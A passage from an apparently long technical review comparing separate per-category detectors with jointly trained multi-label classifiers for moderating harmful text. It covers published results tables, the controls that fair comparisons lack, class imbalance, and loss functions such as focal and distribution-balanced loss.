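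OpenAI discloses less about its current moderation model. OpenAI's announcement, *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, says the model builds on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, with AUPRCs from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Neither document explains whether the categories have separate heads or which layers they share. OpenAI's moderation guide also describes a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, so the company does not rely on one model for every harm.

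Petrak and Krenn (2022) compared one-head and two-head models in *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments*. Moderators and a language expert had rated 6,600 comments from 0 (not misogynist) to 4 (extreme). Both types of model had a head that predicted whether a comment was misogynist, and the two-head models had another that predicted the level. Petrak and Krenn trained on two versions of the labels, one using the raters' most frequent judgment and the other using the most severe. The table gives macro-F1 for the yes/no decision, with the standard deviation across five test splits. The two-head rows are for the variant that treats the levels as ordered.

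| Model | Most frequent label | Most severe label |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, one head | 0.735 ± 0.007 | 0.760 ± 0.008 |
| Smaller BERT, two heads | 0.729 ± 0.008 | 0.770 ± 0.010 |
| Larger BERT, one head | 0.685 ± 0.159 | 0.776 ± 0.005 |
| Larger BERT, two heads | 0.763 ± 0.017 | 0.696 ± 0.196 |

The best result came from two heads with one set of labels and from one head with the other. In both cases, the best model was the larger BERT with whichever number of heads trained stably. Scores for the larger BERT with the other number of heads varied hugely, probably because training failed on some splits. With the smaller BERT, adding the second head changed the score by a point or less. These results provide little evidence about sharing a model between different harms, since both heads predict the same harm at two levels of detail.

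### When joint training reduced severity accuracy

Yu and colleagues report a much larger loss. Their system predicts whether a dialogue is harmful, which of the five types it belongs to, and how severe the harm is on a five-level scale. They compared it with *probes*, small classifiers trained on top of a frozen pretrained encoder. They report both severity results for only two encoders.

| Encoder and task | Probe | Joint training |
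|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa: harm type (macro-F1) | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa: severity (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ERNIE-Mini: harm type (macro-F1) | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| ERNIE-Mini: severity (accuracy) | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Joint training greatly improved the harm-type predictions but lowered severity accuracy by nine or ten points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features already captured how intense a text is, and that training on harm types partly overwrote this information. They also attribute the drop to competing gradients, which they did not measure.

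The experiment lacks an important control, an encoder fine-tuned on severity alone. If that encoder also scored 0.82, the score would be due to fine-tuning, or to how the team did it, and not to the other tasks. The team also kept the version of each model with the best harm-type score, which may not be the best one for severity. Because 91% of the dialogues are in the two lowest severity levels, accuracy is a poor measure of how well either method recognises severe harm.

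A smaller experiment in the same paper complicates the explanation. When the team added two training tasks, identifying the topic and marking the telling words, macro-F1 for severity rose from 0.37 to 0.41 in one version of the system and from 0.41 to 0.46 in another. These are single runs on 1,000 dialogues, but they suggest that some tasks help the model classify severity. An engineer who sees a loss like the one in the table could keep an untouched copy of the encoder for severity, which would mean running two encoders on every text.

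### Using the category's description as input

Another design shares every parameter and has no separate heads. The model receives the text with a description of one category and predicts whether the description applies. Goldzycher (2023) built such a system for a contest on detecting sexism, described in *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10*. To check a post for threats, the system would receive the description "threats, plans to harm and incitement (against women)", a short code for the dataset, and the post. The encoder processes the description and the post together, so it can compute different features of the same post for each category.

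In training, Goldzycher paired each post with its correct description and with one randomly chosen wrong description. To classify a new post, the system runs once per candidate category and picks the category with the highest probability, because each sexist post in the contest had exactly one category. If categories overlap, an engineer would instead apply a threshold to each category's probability.

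The contest had three subtasks: deciding whether a post was sexist, assigning sexist posts to one of four categories, and assigning them to one of eleven subcategories. The table shows the macro-F1 for each, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Sexist or not | 4 categories | 11 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per subtask | 0.840 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| One model per subtask, with descriptions | 0.851 | 0.160 | 0.098 |
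| One model for all subtasks, with descriptions | 0.851 | 0.504 | 0.248 |

Descriptions alone lowered the scores for categories and subcategories, so the large gains came from training on all the subtasks together. These gains probably overstate the benefit of joint training because the baseline was weak. Goldzycher calls the baseline's scores on these two subtasks surprisingly low and attributes them to very rare classes. The separate models for categories and subcategories were also trained only on the sexist posts, while the joint model was trained on all 14,000 posts.

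### From fully separate to fully shared

The table orders the designs by how much their categories share. It includes joint training followed by separate fine-tuning, which Goldzycher also used. Any design with more than one model can also have a router, which selects the models that examine each text.

| Design | What the categories share | What each category has of its own | Can training on one category change another's scores? |
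|---|---|---|---|
| Per-category detectors | At most the pretrained starting weights | Encoder and head | No |
| Joint training, then separate fine-tuning | Starting weights already trained on all categories | Final encoder and head | Only in the joint stage |
| Frozen encoder with separate heads | An encoder that stays fixed | Head | No |
| One joint model per group of categories | The encoder, within a group | Head | Only within a group |
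| Fine-tuned encoder with separate MLP heads | Encoder | Hidden layer and output | Yes, through the encoder |
| Fine-tuned encoder with one MLP | Encoder and hidden layers | Output weights | Yes, through the encoder and hidden layers |
| Category description as input | All parameters | The wording of its description | Yes, through all parameters |

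## Experiments that compare the two designs directly

Sharing an encoder can improve or worsen detection of a category, and theory does not predict which effect will be larger for a given set of harms. Finding out requires training both designs on the same comments. Ozler, Kenski and colleagues did this with two datasets in *Fine-tuning for multi-domain and multi-label uncivil language detection* (2020) and concluded that separate classifiers work better.

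### Separate and joint BERT models on uncivil comments

Ozler and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in three ways. In the first, each label had its own BERT, ending in a single sigmoid. In the second, all labels shared one BERT, with a separate sigmoid for each label. In the third, which they call Joint→Single, they trained a joint model and then used its parameters to initialize a separate model for each label.

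One dataset came from a local newspaper's comment pages, with 3,945 comments for training, 987 in a *development set* (labelled texts used to choose settings) and 1,233 for testing. Its five labels are name-calling, aspersion (disparaging an idea or plan), accusations of lying, vulgarity, and pejorative remarks about how someone speaks. The paper seems to match some labels with the wrong definitions. For instance, it defines vulgarity as a disparaging remark about the way a person communicates, but its example is "Just build the damn mine already!"

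The table gives the F1 scores on these comments. The means are unweighted.

| News comments | Separate, development set | Joint, development set | Separate, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspersion | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lying accusation | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Name-calling | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Pejorative | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Vulgarity | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.466 | 0.454 | 0.348 |

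From the other dataset, the Wikipedia data, Ozler and colleagues used 37,902 comments for training and 312 for evaluation. Here they also trained a joint model on only the three most frequent labels, and they used the Joint→Single procedure only with that model.

| Wikipedia comments | Separate | Joint, six labels | Joint, three labels | Joint→Single, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
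| Obscene | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Insult | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Severe toxic | 0.50 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Identity hate | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Threat | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Mean of first three | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.800 |
| Mean of all six | 0.833 | 0.793 | – | – |
| ROC-AUC | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

The separate models have the higher mean on both datasets, by 0.012 on the news comments and 0.040 on the Wikipedia comments.

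The three-label run tested whether rare labels were holding the joint model back. Without them, its F1 rose on all three frequent labels, and its mean F1 on those labels overtook that of the separate models. Ozler and colleagues conclude that imbalance is part of the problem but not all of it. That seems fair, because the three-label model still trails the separate detector on "toxic", and its higher mean comes entirely from "insult". One sentence in the paper describes the three-label model as at least as good on every label except "insult", but the scores show the reverse. Ozler and colleagues presumably meant the separate models.

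They also point out that the three-label model has the same ROC-AUC as the separate models, 0.990, although it cannot detect threats, severe toxicity or identity hate, and they take this as a sign that ROC-AUC discriminates poorly. But the 0.990 almost certainly covers only the three labels the model was trained to predict. A model with no information about a category gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 for it, so the mean over all six categories could not exceed 0.75.

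### How far these scores can be trusted

The perfect F1 scores for threats and identity hate seem to result from the tiny evaluation set. At the base rates of the full Wikipedia data, 312 comments would include about 30 toxic ones, 17 obscene ones, 15 insults, three severely toxic ones, three cases of identity hate and one threat. A detector that finds the one threat and raises no false alarm has an F1 of 1.00. According to a footnote, the evaluation used the test set, as van Aken and colleagues had done. But that set contains 211 threats, and it is very unlikely that both designs classified every one correctly.

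On Wikipedia, the separate models' F1 scores add up to 0.24 more than the multi-label model's, and severe toxicity accounts for 0.17 of that difference. Without that category, the separate models average 0.900 and the multi-label model 0.886. On severe toxicity, the separate model's F1 of 0.50 could mean one correct flag and two mistakes, and the multi-label model's 0.33 could mean one correct flag and four mistakes, so most of the separate models' advantage may come from two decisions.

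The news comments are a better test because there are more of them, but only the separate models were evaluated on the test set. Their mean F1 fell from 0.466 on the development set to 0.348 on the test set, and F1 for aspersion fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Some of that drop is expected because the models were tuned on the development set. Ozler and colleagues considered 288 possible combinations of settings (four learning rates, three maximum text lengths, six training lengths and four batch sizes), and the best of many scores on 987 comments will be partly luck. We can't tell from the 0.012 gap on the development set whether the joint model's score would have fallen as far or less.

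The paper reports one score per model, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. However, a separate experiment on name-calling looks like an accidental repeat. It used the same kind of one-label BERT and the same news comments, but the F1 on the development set was 0.57 instead of 0.59.

That experiment also tested whether a name-calling detector benefits from extra training data, in this case tweets by local politicians and by Russian trolls. On the news development set, adding both sets of tweets to the news comments raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.65, a gain several times larger than the difference between the two designs. The gain nearly disappeared on the test set, where the pooled detector scored 0.56 and the detector trained on news comments alone scored 0.55.

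Across both datasets, the separate models score higher on six labels, the joint model scores higher on two, and three are tied. If each untied label were a coin toss, the separate models would win at least six of the eight 14% of the time, so the result favours them only slightly. The group kept the one-label design for name-calling. *Model Card for roberta-base-namecalling* (Bethard, Kenski and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer detector trained on about 12,000 posts from four sources, with an F1 of 0.58 on the news comments.

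### When the model changes along with the design

Other comparisons on harmful text changed more than the design. Gunasekara and Nejadgholi, for example, removed very common words for their separate support vector machines but kept them for their joint networks. The networks scored only 0.006 higher in ROC-AUC, a much smaller difference than the separate classifiers showed when the team changed how it turned the text into numbers. With frequencies of words and short phrases as input, the separate classifiers scored 0.542, barely better than guessing. Adding frequencies of character sequences, which can catch misspelled insults, raised their score to 0.976. Averages of word vectors that the team trained itself gave 0.877, and averages of two sets of pretrained vectors gave 0.973 and 0.978.

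Gunasekara and Nejadgholi then tried *stacking*, in which a second-stage model learns from the outputs of earlier models. Theirs received the six category scores from each of two joint networks, along with the comment's length and its frequencies of exclamation marks and capital letters. It could therefore have used a high insult score to correct a doubtful threat score. Its ROC-AUC was 0.9847, which was 0.0003 higher than the better network's. The other categories' scores may have added little information, or the ROC-AUC may already have been too high to improve much.

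The team got a larger gain by labelling the test comments with the stacked model's predictions and training on them. They added nine tenths of these comments at a time to the training data and scored the remaining tenth, which raised the better network's score to 0.9862. This method requires having the test comments during training. Every network in these later experiments was a joint model, so the gain does not show which design is better.

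Research on sexism has a similar gap. *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework* (Parikh, Abburi and colleagues, 2019) uses 13,023 accounts from a website where people describe sexism they have suffered or witnessed. Annotators chose from 23 categories, which the team merged into 14 for its experiments. The paper dismisses binary relevance on the grounds that it requires a great deal of computation and suffers from ignoring correlations, but does not test it. Instead, it compares joint networks with traditional classifiers trained on label power-sets.

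The best joint network had a macro-F1 of 0.685, averaged over three runs, and the best power-set classifier had 0.479. That classifier was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors, whereas the network processed the words in order and also used a version of BERT adapted to accounts of sexism. When Parikh and colleagues used a weaker sentence encoder in a joint network, its macro-F1 was 0.370. So, depending on its encoder, a joint network could score about 0.2 above the best power-set classifier or 0.1 below it.

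The same group did include separate classifiers in a follow-up, *Categorizing Sexism and Misogyny through Neural Approaches* (2021), one of the two papers that Bäumler and colleagues list under both designs. Parikh's thesis on this line of work, *Predictive Models for Human Behaviour* (2021), also describes an intermediate design, an ensemble of multi-label models that each cover a subset of the categories. The subsets may overlap, so a category in three subsets gets three scores. If such an ensemble beats a single joint model, some of the gain may come from averaging.

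The name a paper gives its design can be misleading. *RoBEXedda* (Aru, Emmolo and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry in a sexism-detection contest as using "Binary Relevance", but the entry is a joint model with one shared encoder, two shared hidden layers and six sigmoid outputs. Someone collecting published results for binary relevance would wrongly count it as a set of separate detectors.

### Controlled tests outside harmful text

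Two better-controlled comparisons use other kinds of text, labeled with categories other than harms. Like harm categories, these overlap and vary widely in frequency.

Okasa, de León and colleagues (2024), in *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports*, classified sentences from reviews of applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Human annotators labelled 3,000 sentences with 12 categories, such as whether the sentence is negative or discusses feasibility. The team fine-tuned SPECTER2, a BERT-type encoder pretrained on scientific papers, on 2,500 of these sentences and tested it on the other 500. They compared 12 separate models, one joint model, and a "multi-task" model that has a shared encoder and a small trainable *adapter* for each category.

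| Category | Separate | Joint | Shared encoder with adapters | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight most common (mean) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 15–41% |
| Suitability of methods | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 8.5% |
| Feasibility | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 6.3% |
| Suggestion | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 4.5% |
| Applicant's record in numbers | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| All twelve (mean) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 | |

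The F1 here is the average of the scores for "yes" and "no", so it looks better than the F1 in the rest of this comparison. A model that never answers "yes" to feasibility has an F1 of 0 for "yes" and about 0.97 for "no", which averages 0.48, the same as the joint model's score. The joint model apparently found none of the sentences about feasibility and none about the applicant's record in numbers, while the separate models found most of both. About four fifths of the total gap between the two designs comes from the four rarest categories. For negative statements, the joint model was slightly better, at 0.86 against 0.83.

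The ranking held when Okasa and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different splits of the training data, with means of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.60. This makes their result much more reliable than Ozler and colleagues' result, which came from single runs. The comparison still has two weaknesses. The team kept the proportion of each category the same in both parts of a split, but could not do this for the joint model because many combinations of labels were too rare. The rarest category also had only about eight test sentences, so a different split can change a score considerably.

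The other weakness is the short training. Three passes through 2,500 sentences in batches of ten make 750 updates. If the joint model used the same settings, it had 750 updates to learn all 12 categories, while the separate models had 9,000 between them. The common categories produce most of the early gradient, so the joint model may have stopped training before it learned the rare ones. A run with more passes would have tested this. Okasa and colleagues instead blame rare combinations of labels. Those are a problem for label power-sets, but a joint model with one sigmoid per category can predict combinations that were absent from its training data.

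*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) repeated the comparison with nine encoders. It used 938 sentences from app reviews, labelled with eight emotions and "neutral", and tested each model by *ten-fold cross-validation*, which divides the sentences into ten parts and holds out each part in turn. Both designs used the same ten parts, random seed and threshold. The table gives macro-F1.

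| Encoder | Separate | Joint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 0.450 | 0.329 | +0.121 |
| BERT, large | 0.440 | 0.387 | +0.053 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.327 | 0.380 | −0.053 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.404 | 0.387 | +0.017 |
| DistilBERT | 0.395 | 0.353 | +0.042 |
| DeBERTa-v3, base | 0.286 | 0.218 | +0.068 |
| DeBERTa-v3, large | 0.376 | 0.130 | +0.246 |
| XLNet, base | 0.344 | 0.303 | +0.041 |
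| XLNet, large | 0.243 | 0.193 | +0.050 |

Separate models scored higher than joint models with eight of the nine encoders, and the median difference was 0.050. This result is more convincing because the procedure favored the joint models. For those, Motger and colleagues kept whichever training pass scored best on the held-out part, which inflates the score a little, while for the separate models they used the last pass.

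The gap depends heavily on the encoder, however. Joint training was better by 0.053 with the base version of RoBERTa, but separate detectors were far better with the large DeBERTa. The joint DeBERTa model had a macro-F1 of 0.130, which suggests that it had barely begun to learn. Three passes through fewer than 850 sentences in batches of eight amount to only about 320 updates, so the doubt about training length applies here too.

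As with the grant reviews, the separate models' advantage is in the rarer labels. The best joint model had a slightly higher F1 than the best separate models on each of the four most common emotions, but it never predicted fear, surprise or anger. This comparison is rough because the two had different encoders. With a reweighted loss and synthetic examples of the rarer emotions, the best joint model's score rose by 0.204 to 0.591, a gain about four times the median difference between the designs.

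### Recent results in favour of joint training

Some evidence favours training one model on several labels or tasks. *Beyond Hate* (2026) studied content that combines images and text, using a broad label, hatefulness, and two narrower ones, incivility and intolerance. Training on all three labels together improved predictions for each of them compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *ProBel* (2026) found a similar result for propaganda. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on five tasks that included detecting propaganda, naming the technique and marking the relevant words. The model trained on all five tasks matched or beat the task-specific models in most settings, but was slightly less accurate at marking words.

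These studies differ from the earlier ones in at least two ways that could explain the result. They used much larger pretrained models, which may be able to learn several tasks without interference. Their labels also describe the same thing at different levels of detail, so an example of a particular propaganda technique is also an example of propaganda. Threats and insults are not related in this way. For someone detecting six overlapping but distinct harms, the tests by Ozler and colleagues, Okasa and colleagues, and Motger and colleagues are probably more relevant, even though two of the three involve harmless text.

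### What a fair test must hold fixed

A difference in scores is evidence about the designs only if nothing else that affects the scores has changed. The four studies that compared separate models with joint ones controlled for different factors.

| Study | Same encoder | Same evaluation texts | Tuning | Threshold | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | On the development set, which for Wikipedia was also the evaluation set | Not reported | None |
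| Gunasekara and Nejadgholi | No | Yes | Not reported | Not needed for ROC-AUC | None |
| Okasa and colleagues | Yes | Splits balanced only for separate models | Standard settings | 0.5 | Five folds |
| Motger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Learning rate for each encoder; best pass for joint models only | 0.5, with one to three labels per text | Ten folds, one seed |

Both designs should use the same encoder, with the same pretraining and text preparation. Motger and colleagues' results suggest repeating the comparison with several encoders. Because six separate detectors have more total capacity than one joint model of the same size as each detector, a thorough test would also include a larger joint model that takes as much compute to run as all six.

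Both designs should use the same *data*, with the same labels and the same splits. Extra yes/no datasets for the separate detectors belong in a second experiment, since a detector trained on twice as many examples of threats would probably perform better under either design.

A fair *tuning budget* is harder to define. If an engineer tries 20 settings for the joint model and 20 for each of six detectors, every model gets equal treatment, but the separate design gets 120 training runs and six chances to pick a setting that scored well by luck. Giving both designs the same total computing time is stricter, and the final comparison should use texts that played no part in the tuning. Each model should train until its score on a development set stops improving, because a fixed number of passes through the data may suit one design and stop the other too early.

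The method of setting thresholds can matter more than the choice of design. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 40.4% and a micro-F1 of 73.6% for a joint BERT on part of the Wikipedia test data. Van Aken and colleagues' best single model, an older joint network with a tuned threshold for each category, had a macro-F1 of 78.3% on the full test set. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the joint models' scores are so far apart that comparing separate models from one paper with a joint model from another would be pointless. A comparison should either tune the thresholds for both designs or use AUPRC.

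Finally, each model needs several training runs with different random *seeds*, which set the starting values of the new layers and the order of the training texts. Cross-validation varies the data but not necessarily the seed. Because both designs score the same texts, it is useful to report the difference between their results in each run and how much it varies across runs.

Repeated runs cannot make up for a test set with too few positives. If a detector's true recall on threats is 80%, an estimate from the 211 threats in the full Wikipedia test set has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the test set contains only one threat, measured recall can only be 0% or 100% each time the engineer trains and tests the model.

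## Rare categories and class imbalance

Threats make up only 0.3% of the Wikipedia comments, and some serious harms are much rarer than that in live traffic. Markov and colleagues report that 0.04% of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's users included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. In a second random sample in the same paper, the rates were 0.09% and 0.03%, but that sample seems to have contained only about 6,000 texts, so 0.03% would be about two texts.

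### Precision at production base rates

Suppose a self-harm detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other prompts. In a million prompts at the 0.04% base rate, 400 involve self-harm, and the detector catches 360 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,600. Precision is 360/1,360, or about 26%, so reviewers see almost three false alarms for every real case. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.004% of the other prompts.

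The table shows the precision of a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate at four base rates.

| Category and source | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Wikipedia | 9.58% | 99% |
| Threat, Wikipedia | 0.30% | 73% |
| Self-harm, OpenAI prompts | 0.04% | 26% |
| Hateful threats, OpenAI prompts | 0.017% | 13% |

All four rows correspond to the same point on a ROC curve, because neither recall nor the false-alarm rate depends on the base rate. Any curve through that point has a ROC-AUC of at least 0.9, even when seven out of eight flags are wrong.

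Hate speech is rare on social media. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from one day in 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Public detectors had an average precision (AUPRC) of 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Part of that drop occurs because hate is rarer in the random tweets, and a random ranking's average precision equals the share of posts that are hateful. But the detectors also confused hateful tweets with ones that were offensive but not hateful, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets.

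### How imbalance affects training

A sample of 100,000 comments would contain roughly 300 threats at the rate found in the Wikipedia data. Under cross-entropy, each comment pushes the raw threat score up or down with a strength equal to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. If training starts with every probability at 0.5, all comments push equally hard, so the 99,700 other comments outweigh the threats by about 332 to 1. The model soon learns to give every comment a threat probability near 0.003, the share of threats in the sample.

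Mohammad (2025), in *CoGate-LSTM*, uses "gradient dilution" to mean that a rare category's share of the gradient shrinks with its share of the examples. This is true only at the start of training. Once every threat score is near the base rate of 0.003, each threat contributes a gradient of size 0.997 and each other comment one of 0.003, so the two groups' totals balance. The model can then start to learn what distinguishes threats. If training stops too soon, every threat score stays near the base rate, and a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

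Showing threats more often during training or giving them more weight can speed up this learning and raise the scores, but it can't add kinds of threat that are missing from the 300 in the data.

### Resampling in each design

With separate detectors, the engineer can choose a different sampling ratio for each category. The threat detector could train on 20 copies of each threat while the insult detector trains on the original data. The engineer could also drop most of the negative examples from the threat detector's training set. For a hate detector, it would make sense to keep the negative examples that are offensive, since they cause many of the false alarms.

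A joint model trains on all of a comment's labels each time the comment appears, so repeating threats also repeats any other labels they carry. In a set of 100,000 comments with 300 threats, showing each threat 20 times gives 105,700 training examples, of which 6,000 are threats. The 190 comments labeled as both threats and insults then appear 3,800 times, which raises the number of insults from 4,900 to 8,510.

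| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples that are threats | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| Share of examples that are insults | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Share of insults that are also threats | 3.9% | 45% |

The insult head now gets almost half of its positive examples from the same 190 comments. Repeating threats can also distort its scores. The ambiguous text from earlier has a 0.4 probability of being neither an insult nor a threat, 0.3 of being only an insult, and 0.3 of being both. If every version labelled as a threat appears 20 times, a perfectly trained joint model gives the text an insult score of 0.94 instead of 0.6. Repeating threats changes the ideal insult score only because the two labels are conditionally dependent.

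Wu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets*, analysed a common form of resampling for images. It picks one of C categories at random, then picks a random example from that category. The chance that the example belongs to category i is

p̂ᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ / nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of examples in category j, and nᵢⱼ is the number in both i and j. With only insult and threat to pick from, an engineer might expect equal shares. But 82% of the sampled comments would be insults and 52% would be threats.

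A joint model can avoid this problem by changing the loss instead of the data. Each category has its own term in the loss, so the engineer can multiply the threat term by a weight, or skip it for most of the comments that aren't threats, without changing the insult term. The categories still affect each other through the shared encoder, because a heavily weighted threat term produces larger gradients there.

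### Four loss functions

**Weighted cross-entropy** multiplies the loss on positive examples by w:

L = −[w·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

A common choice for w, the weight on positive examples, is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, which is 332 for threats and 19 for insults. A model that perfectly minimises the weighted loss turns a true probability q into the score wq/(wq + 1 − q). With the threat weight, a comment with a 0.3% chance of being a threat scores 0.5, and one with a 1% chance scores 0.77. This causes many false alarms unless the engineer raises the threshold or corrects the scores.

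**Focal loss** reduces the loss on examples that the model already gets right:

L = −[(1 − p)^γ·y·log p + p^γ·(1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

When focal loss uses γ = 2, a common setting, the loss on a harmless comment with a threat score of 0.04 falls to 1/625 of its usual size. The loss on a missed threat with a score of 0.1 falls only to 81%.

**Asymmetric loss**, introduced in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (2020), treats positives and negatives differently:

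L = −[(1 − p)^γ₊·y·log p + pₘ^γ₋·(1 − y)·log(1 − pₘ)], where pₘ = max(p − m, 0)

A larger exponent for negatives, γ₋, shrinks their loss more. Negatives that score below the margin m add no loss. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), which classifies hateful Arabic memes, uses γ₋ = 4, γ₊ = 1 and m = 0.05.

The table compares the three with ordinary cross-entropy for the threat category, using the settings above.

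| Example and score | Cross-entropy | Weighted | Focal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a threat, 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.00007 | 0 |
| Not a threat, 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.018 | 0.0004 |
| Not a threat, 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 0.99 |
| Threat, 0.10 | 2.30 | 765 | 1.87 | 2.07 |

Asymmetric loss ignores negatives that score below the margin, so training does not push their scores all the way to zero. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) points out that these small remaining scores can add noise if a later model uses them as input.

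**Distribution-balanced loss**, from Wu and colleagues, is meant for use with resampling. In terms of the raw score z, it is

L = r̂·[y·log(1 + e^(−(z − ν))) + (1 − y)·(1/λ)·log(1 + e^(λ(z − ν)))]

The weight r̂ corrects for labels that occur together. It starts from a ratio r, which is 1/n for the category divided by the sum of 1/n over all the comment's labels. For a comment that is both an insult and a threat, r is 0.94 for the threat label and 0.06 for the insult label, so the extra copies barely count as extra insults. A smoothing step then keeps the weights away from zero.

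The shift ν is larger for rare categories. For threats it can be 5.8, so the loss treats a raw score of 0 as a probability of 0.3%. Training then doesn't need to push thousands of raw scores far below zero. A factor λ above 1 makes the loss on negatives shrink faster once their scores are below ν.

### Results on text

*Balancing Methods for Multi-label Text Classification with Long-Tailed Class Distribution* (Huang, Giledereli and colleagues, 2021) tests several of these losses on Reuters news articles covering 90 topics. Its version of distribution-balanced loss also includes the focal factor. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

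| Method | All topics | Topics with 35 or more examples | Topics with 8 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate support vector machines | 51.6 | 78.5 | 13.8 |
| Joint network, cross-entropy | 47.3 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| Joint network, focal loss | 56.8 | 82.6 | 15.4 |
| Joint network, distribution-balanced loss | 64.5 | 83.5 | 31.4 |

The choice of loss made little difference for common topics but a large difference for rare ones. It also determined whether the joint network did better overall than the separate classifiers, although the separate classifiers were a different kind of model. The co-occurrence weight helped only when combined with the gentler treatment of negatives. Adding only the weight to focal loss lowered macro-F1 to 54.4, while adding only the gentler treatment raised it to 60.7.

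Recent tests on abusive or divisive text give mixed results for the simpler losses. Guo and Chang (2026), in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, trained a multilingual model to identify the targets of polarised posts, such as political or religious groups. They call their method binary relevance, but it appears to be one network with several sigmoid outputs. In the five languages for which they list results, macro-F1 averaged 0.435 with cross-entropy, 0.505 with focal loss and 0.534 with weighted cross-entropy, though focal loss scored higher than weighting in two of the five. Weighting helped less across all 22 languages, where it raised the average from 0.492 to 0.527.

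*MUTEX* (2026), which marks toxic words in Urdu, found almost no difference between weighted cross-entropy (60.0% F1) and focal loss (59.4%). Its data is much less imbalanced, since 28% of the tokens are toxic.

### When a detector has too few positives

A separate threat detector built on BERT has about 110 million parameters, so it can memorise the 300 threats it learns from in the running example. If a username happens to occur in three threats, repeating each threat 20 times shows the detector that username 60 times, always with the label "threat". Dropping negatives instead can leave the detector with few harmless uses of "kill", so it may treat the word itself as a threat.

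A shared encoder should be less prone to such mistakes, but Wu and colleagues argue that a joint model's outputs for rare categories can still overfit to a few positive examples.

*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (Karki, Kafle and Ghimire, 2026) reports some evidence that sharing helps. The task was to sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six mutually exclusive classes. The 42,959 training messages included only 60 threats and 24 examples of extremism. A model trained with focal loss and 100 synthetic extremist messages had a macro-F1 of 0.525. Adding 16,225 harmful Wikipedia comments, including 478 threats, to the training data raised it to 0.551.

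The score rose further, to 0.588, when Karki and colleagues added two yes/no heads to the same encoder, one for threats and one for extremism. The system used these heads only to help train the encoder, not to classify new messages. However, they also added written explanations to some training messages and used a loss that pulls messages of the same class together, so the heads' own contribution is unknown.

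Guo and Chang found a small effect in the opposite direction. Sharing an encoder among their three tasks raised average macro-F1 from 0.788 to 0.792 for deciding whether a post was polarised. It lowered the average from 0.565 to 0.554 for identifying the targets of polarisation and from 0.485 to 0.476 for identifying its forms. They suggest that sharing the encoder with the yes/no task hurt performance on the rarest labels.

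Separate models also did better on rare labels in the controlled tests on grant reviews and app reviews, in one case with only about 40 positive training sentences. Rare labels can also interfere with common ones in a joint model. In Ozler and colleagues' three-label run, the joint model's scores on frequent labels rose after the rare ones were removed.

### Synthetic examples

New examples of a rare category can add variety that resampling cannot. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write texts about self-harm, with prompts that randomly varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and a required word. Some prompts also banned the phrase "self-harm", so the classifier couldn't rely on it.

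For hate, the team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket". Only the sentences about people counted as hateful, so the model had to learn that neither a group's name nor a negative adjective is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

The team trained their joint model on about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and finally 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic for six of the eight categories, averaged over three runs.

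| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With production texts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
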